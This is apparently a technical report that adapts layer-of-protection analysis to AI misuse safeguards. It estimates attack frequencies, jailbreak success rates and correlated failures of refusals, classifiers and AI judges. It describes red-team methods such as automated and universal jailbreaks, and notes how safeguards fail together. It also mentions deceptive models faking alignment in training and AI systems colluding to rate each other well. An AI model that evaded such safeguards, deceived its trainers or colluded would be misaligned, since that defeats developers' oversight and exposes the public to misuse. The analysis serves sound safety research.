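Ordinary LOPA allows the safety system to fail in 1 of every 113 demands. With the values Tantawy and colleagues chose, *a* = 0.003 and *b* = 0.0426, the numerator falls to about 0.23 and the denominator is about 116, so the system may fail physically in only 1 of every 500 demands. The limit is stricter because attacks account for most of the risk that the target allows, which leaves less for physical faults.

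If *a* rises to about 0.0067, the plant cannot meet the target by buying more reliable equipment, even if the data link is perfectly secure. It has to improve its security or add another layer.

#### What Cyber LOPA has to assume

The method needs probabilities for attacks, and Tantawy and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about how to estimate them. For the control system, they drew an attack tree, which shows the routes an attacker could take and the steps in each. They estimated the probability of each step from their own attempts to break in and a public database of software weaknesses. For example, they put the chance of gaining full control of the controller at 0.1. From the full tree, they calculated a probability of 0.033 that a direct attack would defeat the control system.

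An error of 0.001 in *a* changes the required reliability by about 15% when attacks on the safety system are unlikely to succeed, and by about 80% close to the limit.

The frequency of attacks is harder to estimate. The example uses 0.01 attacks a year, or one a century. Tantawy and colleagues suggest estimating insider attacks from the number of employees with access to each part of the network. They say an accurate estimate is impossible for attacks by outsiders, and propose a range that depends on circumstances such as how well known the company is. For engineers who don't want to commit to a figure, they propose a sensitivity analysis.

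An AI company could use the same approach for theft of its model weights, since it knows how many employees have access to them. It would be less useful for a public chatbot, where almost every attacker is an outsider. The formula also gives each attack the same chance of success, so it does not represent an attacker who learns from a failed attempt and tries again.

### Measuring the effort needed to defeat safeguards

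Another approach is to measure how long it takes to defeat the safeguards, then estimate how many attackers would persist that long. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could do this. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

Without safeguards, the developer's AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. They count a project as a misuse attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

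Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the help a novice would need. A red team then tries to get the model to answer them despite the safeguards. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as useful as the unprotected model's answer). Each red-teamer's results are plotted as a curve showing how many requests they fulfilled and how long it took.

The red team should be at least as capable as the novices it represents. Its members can start with the easiest requests, search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets. They earn more when they defeat more safeguards, and they hold no shares in the company, because a shareholder might prefer the model to pass.

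Frequent bans would make the experiment slow and its results erratic, so the developer lets the red-teamers keep their accounts, tells them when they would have lost one, and adds time to their score. A second red team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, a delay that the earlier calculation about bans left out. Experts estimate the time for methods that are illegal to test.

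#### The uplift model

The developer next converts the extra time into a change in risk. For a given version of the assistant, the yearly risk is:

R = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year (not the attack probability in Cyber LOPA), and *D* is the average damage from a successful attempt. The function *p*(*t*) gives the chance of success after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to continue. The integral is the average chance of success over all attackers.

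Safeguards slow the novice down. A novice might need 10 days with an unprotected assistant to reach a certain chance of success. If getting the same answers past the safeguards takes another 20 days, reaching that chance takes 30 days, and many novices will have given up by then.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that novices make ten attempts a year. Eight stop after 30 days and two after 90, and the safeguards triple the time needed to succeed.

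| Version | Success after 30 days | Success after 90 days | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.018 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1% | 5% | 0.18 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.2% | 1% | 0.036 |

The uplift is the difference from the first row. It is 0.162 successes a year without safeguards and 0.018 with them, so the safeguards reduce it by a factor of nine. The developer multiplies each figure by the damage per success to get the added risk.

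Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model:

1. A novice cannot succeed in less than two weeks.
2. The number of attempts each year is fixed, and they are spread evenly.
3. Each attempt is independent of the others.
4. The assistant affects risk only by changing the time needed.
5. Novices make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards.
6. They want a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more.

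They accept that some of these assumptions are false but say the developer can choose figures that make the result pessimistic. The second assumption is the hardest to correct for this way, because a capable assistant might tempt people who would otherwise never have tried, and the red team's results cannot show how many.

#### When the safeguards weaken after release

Far more people can look for jailbreaks after release than before. The developer therefore continues red-teaming and promises to fix any dangerous weakness within a month, by repairing the safeguards or restricting access.

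To test whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden failure. Novices begin their attempts at random times. At a chosen moment, someone releases a universal jailbreak, and from then on the safeguards have no effect. The yearly risk rises gradually because the novices still need time to finish their projects. In the example, the risk takes three months to cross the developer's threshold, leaving two months to spare.

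The simulation adds three assumptions:

- Once the safeguards fail, the assistant behaves exactly like the unprotected version.
- A novice's further progress depends only on their current chance of success and the assistant they are using.
- The jailbreak does not change how many people try or when they start.

The third is doubtful, because news of a working jailbreak could prompt people to start at once. The three-month result also depends on the example's settings and applies only to slow projects, since a month's delay would not protect against a cyberattack that takes an afternoon. Clymer and colleagues leave faster attacks as an open problem.

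The final safety case combines four main claims: the assistant adds serious risk only through the route that the developer studied, the tests do not underestimate that risk over the next month, the developer will correct problems in time, and the safeguards will stay in place. Much of the evidence that the uplift model is pessimistic enough is expert judgement, and Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. The model's main advantage over a simple PFD is that the developer can measure the time needed to defeat the safeguards and keep measuring it after release.

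### Asking experts how many people will try

The number of attempts still has to come from somewhere. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide the yearly harm from one kind of misuse into four parts:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They first estimate each part without AI, using past incidents and case studies. They then ask experts how the estimates would change if attackers had an AI model of a certain ability. They describe that ability with a task from a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. For example, they might ask an expert how many attacks a criminal group would launch each year if it had a model that could reliably solve that task but none harder.

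Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between those two values. The experts then discuss their answers as a group and can revise them. The process can take up to a month of part-time work for a single type of attack.

A Monte Carlo simulation then picks values at random from the experts' ranges, multiplies them and repeats this many times. Each calculation uses values from only one expert, so that one person's high estimate of the number of attackers isn't combined with another's low estimate of their success. The result is a range of possible yearly damage.

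In one check of the method, the researchers altered three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons given for those three. He objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the check involved one person and did not test whether he could recognise a wrong figure for the number of attackers.

Experts seem to disagree most about how often people will test safeguards. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks and asked nine experts to estimate the effects of AI in one of them. The estimates varied much more for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than for the chances of success, partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, while a count has no upper limit.

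Suppose, using invented numbers, that experts expect 5 to 50 groups, 2 to 20 attempts per group each year, and a success rate of 1% to 5%. The lowest combination gives 0.1 successful attacks a year and the highest gives 50, a 500-fold difference. The numbers of groups and attempts account for a factor of 100, and the success rate accounts for a factor of 5. Better tests of the safeguards would narrow only the range for the success rate.

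The method also leaves out the way a higher success rate can attract more attackers. Suppose 20 groups each make five attempts a year and 2% of attempts succeed, giving two successful attacks a year. Doubling the success rate gives four, or eight if the better odds also attract twice as many groups. Murray, Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model this effect.

### The objection that the frequencies are guesses

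A critic could object that multiplying guesses only produces a more precise-looking guess, and there is good evidence for this. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) use a similar formula for cyberattacks and say that they chose the attack volumes and success probabilities themselves as illustrative values. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to set any numerical limit.

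*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), based partly on a workshop with 22 experts, adds that most models describe a fixed attack against a fixed defence, although both sides adapt. It also points out that nobody can check a forecast of catastrophic misuse against past cases, because no such catastrophe has happened. A flood model can at least be compared with flood records.

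Supporters of these estimates do not claim that the exact figures are reliable. In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues advise against using their figures for decisions at this stage. They argue that publishing numbers lets experts see exactly where they disagree, which is difficult when one calls the risk "significant" and another calls it "moderate".

Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models and comparing them. Two models may give different estimates of the yearly damage but the same answer about which safeguard would reduce it most, which can help a company decide what to improve first. Comparing the risk with a limit, such as the target frequency in LOPA, is more demanding because the company needs an estimate that is unlikely to be too low. A model that covers only some of the possible attacks may well underestimate the risk.

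In the ban example, a company can estimate how much an account limit would help without knowing how many attackers there are. If the limit works and the other assumptions hold, restricting each attacker to one account instead of ten reduces the number who get through about eightfold, whether 2 people try each year or 200.

The company can also turn the calculation around. Suppose it will accept one attacker getting through every ten years, a frequency of 0.1 a year. With one account each, it can tolerate:

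0.1 ÷ 0.048 = about 2 attackers a year

If each attacker has ten accounts, the company can tolerate only about one attacker every four years. It can then say that its safeguards are sufficient if no more than two such attackers try each year and none can get a second account. Outsiders can challenge either condition without accepting a single estimate of how many attackers exist.

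## Whether AI safeguards fail together

As with the layers around a petrol tank, an analyst can multiply the probabilities of failure on demand (PFDs) of AI safeguards only if the safeguards fail independently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says of layered AI defences that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". A layer's worth depends partly on how often it fails in the same cases as the others.

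### Joint failure of two layers

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give an exact formula for two layers that receive the same input:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two PFDs, and ρ is the correlation between the failures, which is 0 if the layers fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. LOPA uses only the first term, p₁p₂.

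Suppose that a model's trained refusals and a classifier each fail in 10% of cases, with a correlation of 0.5:

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.01 + 0.045 = 0.055

Both layers fail in 5.5% of cases, not 1%. Once the refusal has failed, the classifier fails 55% of the time, so it should get about a 1.8-fold credit instead of a tenfold one.

A small correlation between failures matters more when the layers are reliable. If two layers each fail 1% of the time and their failures have a correlation of 0.1, both fail together 0.109% of the time, about 11 times the 0.01% expected if they failed independently.

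The formula describes layers that work side by side. In a real system, one layer may change the text the next one receives, in which case PFDs measured separately may no longer apply.

### One cause that defeats both layers

Engineers often describe the same problem by separating the shared cause from the layers' own faults. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, uses this form in a discussion of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva:

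P(both fail) = c + (1 − c) × q₁q₂

The shared cause defeats both layers with probability c. When it is absent, the layers fail independently with probabilities q₁ and q₂. If q₁ and q₂ are 0.01 and c is 0.001:

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0011

The probability of joint failure, 0.0011, is again about 11 times the product, 0.0001. The shared cause accounts for roughly nine in ten of the joint failures, so making each layer ten times more reliable would lower the probability only to 0.0010. Halving the probability of the shared cause would lower it to 0.0006.

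Sakharov offers the formula as an illustration, and c is usually hard to estimate. For AI safeguards, c also depends on the attacker. If one staff login can be used to switch off both the classifier and the account monitoring, an intruder who steals it can defeat both layers every time, even if they rarely fail together for anyone else.

### What AI safeguards may share

Sakharov's list of parts that two protective systems may share includes sensors, power supplies, networks, software and maintenance procedures. In the fuel-storage studies, the shared part was often a tank gauge. A company with a hosted AI model could check for the following:

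| Shared part | Layers that may rely on it | How it could defeat them |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | The main model, and a classifier built from the same model | Both misread the same unusual wording |
| Training data | Trained refusals and the classifier | The examples leave out one kind of dangerous request |
| Definition of harm | Trained refusals, the classifier and human reviewers | The policy omits a dangerous topic, so no layer looks for it |
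| Login system | Trusted-access checks, request limits and suspension | An attacker takes over an account with special permissions |
| Operating team | The classifier, monitoring and suspension | One mistaken change or an understaffed weekend weakens all of them |

These are things to look for, not findings about a particular company. Layers that look different can still share a part. Sakharov points out that several monitoring systems at the accelerator measure different things but may rely on the same equipment to remove the beam. Similarly, a classifier and a human reviewer may detect misuse in different ways but depend on the same account system to stop the user.

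A classifier bought from another developer may not fail independently of the other safeguards. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but accurate models also tended to share errors when they came from different companies. The study tested exam answers, not safeguards, so it gives analysts a reason to check for shared errors but no figure to use in a layer-of-protection analysis.

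Analysts can also count one layer's work twice. A refusal may come from a separate guardrail or from the protected model itself. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) reports that a guardrail produced 0%, 41–45% or 99% of the refusals credited to it in three settings that would look identical in a table of results. An analyst who credits the guardrail with all the refusals and also credits the model for declining counts some refusals twice.

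### Seven safeguards around two older models

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how a set of AI safeguards failed together. They used two small open-weight models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, and 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. They tested seven safeguards:

- a filter for improbable text;
- a detector of unusual character patterns;
- a guard classifier, which is a separate model that checks both requests and answers;
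- two probes that look for signs of harm in the model's internal activity, at different depths;
- an instruction that encourages the model to refuse;
- a method that runs several altered copies of the request and returns an answer from the majority.

The researchers used an automated attack to try to get the model to answer each request, and they gave the attack information about the safeguard it faced. They ran it three times against each safeguard and three times against the unprotected model. An automatic grader classified each answer as harmful or not.

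They distinguish three quantities that people often confuse:

| Quantity | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Shared vulnerability | Whether attackers can get the same harmful requests past each safeguard, using a different prompt for each |
| Shared failure | Whether two safeguards fail on the same prompt |
| Remaining risk | How often attacks on the complete set of safeguards succeed |

The correlation formula requires data on shared failure, where the same prompt defeats both safeguards. An experiment that attacks each safeguard separately measures shared vulnerability, which can be quite different. For example, one prompt might get a dangerous recipe past the first safeguard, and another prompt might get the same recipe past the second. If each safeguard would have blocked the prompt that beat the other, using both could stop both prompts.

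#### Some requests are easier than others

To get a baseline for shared vulnerability, the researchers compared repeated attacks on the unprotected model. The runs tended to succeed on the same requests, with an average correlation of 0.620. Because no safeguard was present, shared weaknesses between safeguards could not have caused the correlation.

No pair of safeguards had a correlation distinguishable from the baseline. Among the 15 pairs without the guard classifier, correlations ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. The highest was only 0.026 above the baseline, and the three estimates used to calculate the baseline ranged from 0.564 to 0.658. The six pairs with the guard classifier had correlations of 0.110 or less, mainly because the classifier blocked almost everything and left few failures to compare.

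This does not show that the safeguards were independent, since independence would mean a correlation near 0. The correlation could arise without a shared mechanism, though, because some requests are easier to get answered than others.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose half of the requests are easy and half are hard. Two safeguards each fail on 90% of the easy requests and 10% of the hard ones, and within each group they fail independently. Each safeguard then fails on 50% of all requests, so the product rule predicts that both will fail on 25%. The correct figure is:

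½ × (0.9 × 0.9) + ½ × (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.41

The correlation is 0.64, although the two safeguards have no parts in common.

Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated how much of the correlation came from differences between requests. With Vicuna, these differences accounted for 71% or 83% of the correlation among the 15 pairs, depending on the method. The rest could come from shared mechanisms, the way the benchmark was built, or the grader.

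Correlated failures raise the risk in a LOPA whatever their cause, but the best remedy depends on the cause. If some requests can easily get past any safeguard, replacing one safeguard with a different type may achieve little, and it may be better to make the model itself less willing or able to answer those requests. The analyst can also use separate scenarios for easy and hard requests. In the invented example, multiplication is valid within each group, and the probability that all the safeguards fail is 81% for easy requests and 1% for hard ones. The analyst should use 81%, not the average, for an attacker whose project depends on an easy request.

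#### Safeguards that change nothing

To measure shared failure, the researchers next collected 800 prompts from all the attacks on Vicuna and gave them to every safeguard. The text filter and one of the probes blocked none of the prompts, so both passed on the model's own answers. This explains their correlation of 1.000, which therefore does not show that they had the same weakness. Two other safeguards blocked 7 and 30 prompts, while the guard classifier blocked 786.

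A high block rate can mislead as well. With Llama-2, which refuses more readily, one probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts but hardly changed how many attacks succeeded, because most of the blocked prompts would have failed anyway. An analyst who used that block rate to support a PFD of 0.36 would credit the probe with refusals the model would have made alone. The analyst also needs results for the same prompts with no safeguard.

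#### The complete set

Because the guard classifier did most of the work, the researchers also attacked the other six safeguards together. With Vicuna, they compared three figures:

| Six safeguards without the guard classifier | Requests that the attack got answered |
|---|---|
| Best single safeguard | 65% |
| Prediction from separate tests | 47% |
| Complete set, measured | 57% |

The prediction counts the requests on which all six safeguards had failed when tested separately. It was too optimistic, as more than half of the expected improvement over the best single safeguard did not occur. The same happened with Llama-2, where the prediction was 1.3% and the measured figure was 6.3%. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between safeguards that testing each one separately cannot reveal.

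Multiplying the six separate success rates, as in a careless LOPA, gives about 14% for Vicuna, which is even further from 57%. This is partly because each rate already includes the model's own refusals, so the multiplication credits them six times.

The attack succeeded on 2.3% of requests with all seven safeguards in place, compared with 3.0% with the guard classifier alone. There were too few successes to tell whether the other six safeguards had helped.

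#### A different attack

Without safeguards, the first attack succeeded on 74% of requests to Vicuna. The guard classifier cut this to 3%, about a 25-fold reduction. The researchers then tried a second family of attacks, which tested about a thirtieth as many prompts per request, and 19% of these attacks got past the classifier.

The second family of attacks succeeded on only 22% of requests against the unprotected model, so the safeguard appeared to reduce success from 22% to 19%, or about 1.2-fold. This comparison is rough because each attack searched for its own prompts, but it makes crediting the safeguard with a 25-fold reduction against attackers in general very hard to defend. The second attack did better than the first only against the safeguard that had looked strongest, and did worse against all the others.

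### What carries over to current systems

The percentages should not be used in a LOPA for a current frontier model. Both test models are small and about three years old. The study covered only single-message attacks and used one benchmark. Alotaibi and Ahmed say that the results may not hold for larger models, companies' own safeguards or longer conversations. Their stack was also unusual in having one strong safeguard and several that did almost nothing.

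Human review of the answers was also limited to one researcher, who checked 618 difficult or sampled answers without seeing the grader's verdicts and judged more of them harmful than the grader had. Using the researcher's judgements lowered the baseline correlation to 0.594, and no pair without the guard classifier had a correlation above that, so the main conclusion did not depend on the grader.

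The formulas and the distinction between separate attacks, shared prompts and the complete system also apply to newer systems, because neither depends on how a safeguard works. A developer should therefore state which attacks produced a PFD and test the safeguards together. Separate tests made the complete set look too safe on both models wherever there were enough successful attacks to tell, but it is less certain that they always will.

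The method becomes harder to use as safeguards improve. On the unprotected Llama-2, the first attack succeeded on only about 15% of requests, and estimates of the baseline correlation ranged from 0.171 to 0.504. If two strong layers fail together in 0.1% of attempts, a developer needs about 10,000 attempts to see ten joint failures. Automated tests can make that many attempts, but skilled human attackers probably cannot.

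### A follow-up with newer models

Yang (2026) asked a similar question about AI agents in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*. Other software can examine an action an agent proposes, such as deleting a database or publishing a password, and block it before it happens. Yang tested a layer of 174 fixed rules and several AI judges, including recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI, on 1,119 proposed actions. The layers should have blocked 560 of them.

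Two of the Anthropic judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their misses were independent, about 1.1% of the dangerous actions would get past both judges, but 5.2% did. The rule layer missed 13.4% on its own and 1.3% when combined with one of the judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

The raw counts show how much credit the second layer earned in each pair:

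| Layers | Dangerous actions the first layer missed | Of these, missed by the second layer too | Credit for the second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge, then another AI judge | 59 | 29 | 2-fold |
| Fixed rules, then an AI judge | 75 | 7 | 11-fold |

Yang added a judge from a different company, a DeepSeek model, but it shared misses with the other judges about as strongly as the Anthropic models did with each other. As in the earlier study, the reason for the shared misses is unclear. Estimates of the share due to some actions being harder to judge ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on the method.

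Improving a layer did not always improve the stack. Yang added rules for cloud services, which reduced the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% under a stricter count of misses. But the new rules caught no action that any combination of three judges had missed. A LOPA would have recorded a lower PFD for the rule layer and therefore a lower risk, even though the same dangerous actions got through.

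A judge could refer an action to a person instead of blocking or allowing it, so the miss rate depended on how referrals were counted. The OpenAI model referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if every referral counted as a success and 9.8% if none did. The study included no human reviewers, so its results don't establish which figure is right. In a bowtie, a referral is only part of a barrier unless someone is available to stop the action.

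The rules missed 53% of dangerous actions in a collection that covered services they were not designed for. A layer that fails independently of the others can still fail too often to be useful.

Yang did not test attackers who adapted to the safeguards, and someone who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them. The statistical tests found no detectable correlation between the rules and judges on the main data, but this does not establish that they were independent. On another research team's collection, they were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. The study supports combining different kinds of layers, but the 11-fold credit applies to its own test actions, not to determined attackers.

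### Shared weaknesses in alignment training

Alignment techniques, which aim to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, may also fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but 10% if they always fail together.

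Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. They found that three techniques that fit easily into current training methods share almost all of their weaknesses. These are having people rate the model's answers, having another AI system rate them, and weak-to-strong generalisation, which uses a less capable supervisor to train a more capable model.

All three could fail if a model only pretended to share its developers' aims during training, if judging an answer were no easier than producing it, or if a model behaved well in training but differently in new situations. One difference is that AI systems could collude to give each other good ratings, which is not a risk when people provide all the ratings.

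Some other techniques have different weaknesses. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Dung and Mai think this could expose a deceptive model, but not if the two systems colluded. Representation engineering changes patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty. Collusion would not affect it, but a deceptive model might defeat it. Dung and Mai therefore suggest studying whether the two techniques can work together.

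Dung and Mai base these judgements on the literature, not on measured failure rates, and call their analysis exploratory. They focus mainly on AI systems that cause harm on their own initiative. In a misuse bowtie, their argument applies mostly to trained refusals. A company that trains refusals with both human and AI ratings has only one barrier, because both kinds of training shape the same model's behaviour.

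### How much credit a correlated layer deserves

Correlated layers can still be useful. As Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, a second layer reduces the risk whenever it blocks something that the first one lets through. In the example at the start of this section, adding a classifier lowered the failure probability from 10% to 5.5%, a much smaller reduction than the drop to 1% calculated by multiplying the layers' failure probabilities.

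The strictest LOPA rule, which counts layers with a shared part as one, can therefore be too pessimistic. For Yang's two judges, it would give a miss rate of 10.5%, but the measured rate for the pair was 5.2%. Multiplying the judges' separate miss rates would give 1.1%. An analyst with data on both layers can instead multiply the first layer's PFD by the second layer's PFD in the cases where the first has failed, which was 29 out of 59 for these judges. Without such data, it is safer to count the two layers as one.

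Correlation also affects which layer to add. A company with one layer that fails 10% of the time could add a second that also fails 10% of the time, but whose failures have a correlation of 0.5 with the first layer's. Both would then fail together 5.5% of the time. If the company instead added a layer that fails 30% of the time but independently, both would fail together 3% of the time. The less reliable layer is the better choice here, and Dung and Mai argue similarly for research into alignment techniques with unusual weaknesses.

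How a company combines its layers also matters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The best model answered 90.5% correctly, but a majority vote of all 15 answered only 84.3% correctly because many models made the same mistakes. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. If safeguards block a request when any one of them flags it, they can benefit from a single correct judgment that a majority vote might overrule.

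Blocking a request whenever any one safeguard flags it also blocks more harmless requests. Without safeguards, Vicuna refused 8 of 100 harmless requests. With all seven of Alotaibi and Ahmed's safeguards, it refused 83, including 23 that it had not refused with any one of them alone.

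## Credit for the barriers a developer runs

An analyst filling in the PFD column for an AI misuse scenario has five developer-run barriers to consider. Each must detect a problem, decide what to do and act in time, as an automatic trip on a petrol tank does.

| Barrier | What detects | What decides | What acts | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model | The model | The model declines | Before it answers |
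| Input and output classifiers | Programs that score the text | A limit on the score | Software that blocks the answer | Within seconds |
| Account monitoring | A program that flags conversations | Usually a human reviewer | Staff who suspend the account | Often hours or days later |
| Identity check or vetting | A check of documents or background | Staff or software | A login system that denies access | Before the first request |
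| Security of model weights | Alerts about unusual access | Security staff or software | Systems that stop the copying | Before the copy is complete, if it works |

Developers' own lists of barriers are longer. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also includes a bug bounty, threat intelligence and rapid response. These are degradation controls, so any benefit from them should be counted in the PFDs of the classifiers and monitoring.

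### How much testing a credit needs

A safeguard that blocks every attack in a test may still have a high PFD. One that fails on 10% of demands has a 35% chance of blocking every attack in a test of ten.

For a PFD of *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent demands is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A developer can claim with 95% confidence that the PFD is no higher than *p* once that chance falls to 5% or less:

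n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p), rounded up

| PFD claimed | Demands needed with no failures | Demands needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 46 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,742 |

As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible PFD after a test with no failures is 3 divided by the number of demands. If the developer finds a failure and repairs the safeguard, the count should start again, because the earlier results came from a different safeguard.

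The calculation is valid only if the demands are independent and representative of real ones. An engineer can meet both conditions fairly well for a level switch, since petrol rises past it in much the same way every time.

### Why attackers don't make a representative sample

The non-profit FAR.AI tested four models in July 2026 for its *AI Security Leaderboard*. The testers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources. They combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and experts used them to put together another 500. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five subject areas.

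| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 |

Among random combinations tested on Gemini, 1.8% were universal jailbreaks. The share was about 26 times as high among attacks that experts built from the same pool. Random sampling normally makes a test more trustworthy, but here it can understate the risk because a skilled attacker does not choose at random.

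Testers found no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random attacks, which puts the 95% upper limit at 0.3% of such attacks. The pool allows more than 100 million combinations, so the result is compatible with as many as 300,000 universal jailbreaks that the testers did not try.

FAR.AI also left out attacks that adjust themselves to the model's responses. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. FAR.AI's test was from the month before, so it could not have included this attack.

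The test prompts may also not be independent. If 299 prompts are variations on ten ideas, they may amount to only about ten independent demands. With no failures, ten demands support a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.26, rather than the 0.01 that 299 independent demands would support.

Models may also behave differently during a test. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. A model that refuses because it recognises a test may not refuse a real attacker.

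A partial remedy is to count one skilled attacker's whole project as a single demand. If each tester works for 40 hours, showing a PFD of 0.1 requires 1,160 hours of testing with no failures, and showing a PFD of 0.01 requires 11,960 hours. The result applies only to attackers who are no better than the testers and have no newer methods.

### Refusal training

The credit for refusal training depends on who is making the request. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a test in which 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against a model with safety training but no classifiers. Against those attacks, the training had a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.86, so its credit is only a 1.2-fold reduction in risk.

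Someone who asks for a weapon recipe without a jailbreak is easier to stop, but unskilled users can copy other people's jailbreaks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of its test, estimates that a person could find the building blocks of some working jailbreaks in about 15 minutes with a search engine.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the model refuses 99% of direct requests and that a quarter of unskilled users copy a jailbreak that works 86% of the time. The PFD for the whole group is:

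0.75 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.86 = 0.22

That is a credit of about 4.5-fold, even though the model refuses nearly every direct request. A developer should therefore test refusals with published jailbreaks as well as plain questions. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that measures whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques and whether models still answer harmless requests.

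A PFD applies to only one version of a model. OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol after observing "regressions in jailbreak resistance", according to the system card that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A LOPA that reused an earlier model's PFD would not have reflected the decline.

An analyst also cannot predict the strength of a model's safeguards from its general ability. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that capability scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. Safeguards can also improve in one subject without improving in others. In the *AI Security Leaderboard* tests, experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but the newer model had as many or more in each of the other four areas.

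### Classifiers

Classifiers act quickly and don't depend on the model's willingness to refuse. The most detailed results come from Anthropic, which tested its own system.

Its first version, which Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes, used separate classifiers for the user's input and the model's output. On the attacks that had succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers, it lowered the success rate to 4.4%. Once the model's refusals had failed, the classifiers therefore failed in about 5% of cases:

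0.044 ÷ 0.86 = 0.051

That is a 20-fold credit against those attacks. Anthropic also ran a bug bounty, in which participants found one universal jailbreak.

Some harmful exchanges look harmless when the question or the answer is read alone. Anthropic therefore replaced its separate input and output classifiers with one that reads the question and answer together, which cut successful attacks by human red-teamers by more than half. Because the separate classifiers could both miss the same exchanges, an analyst who counted them as two independent layers would have given them too much credit.

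#### Two stages but one layer

In the current version, a probe of the model's internal activity screens every exchange using little compute. It passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger combination of probe and classifier, which makes the final decision.

This arrangement saves computing power, but it does not provide two chances to catch an attack. If the probe misses a dangerous exchange, the stronger stage never examines it. Suppose the probe misses 2% of dangerous exchanges and the stronger stage wrongly clears 5% of those it receives. The PFD is:

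1 − (0.98 × 0.95) = 0.069

Multiplying the two miss rates would give 0.001, about 70 times too low. The correct calculation has the same form as the one for a tank gauge and an operator, where the alarm fails if either one fails. The design does let Anthropic make the probe very sensitive, because a false alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

#### One set of results, very different credits

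Anthropic's red-teamers spent over 1,700 hours on the current system and made 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. The table shows the highest PFD compatible with these results at 95% confidence for each definition of a demand. The rows for longer attacks assume the hours divide into independent projects.

| One demand | Number of demands | PFD, counting the vulnerability as a failure | PFD, counting only universal jailbreaks |
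|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 198,000 | 0.000024 | Not applicable |
| A 40-hour project | 42 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| A 100-hour project | 17 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

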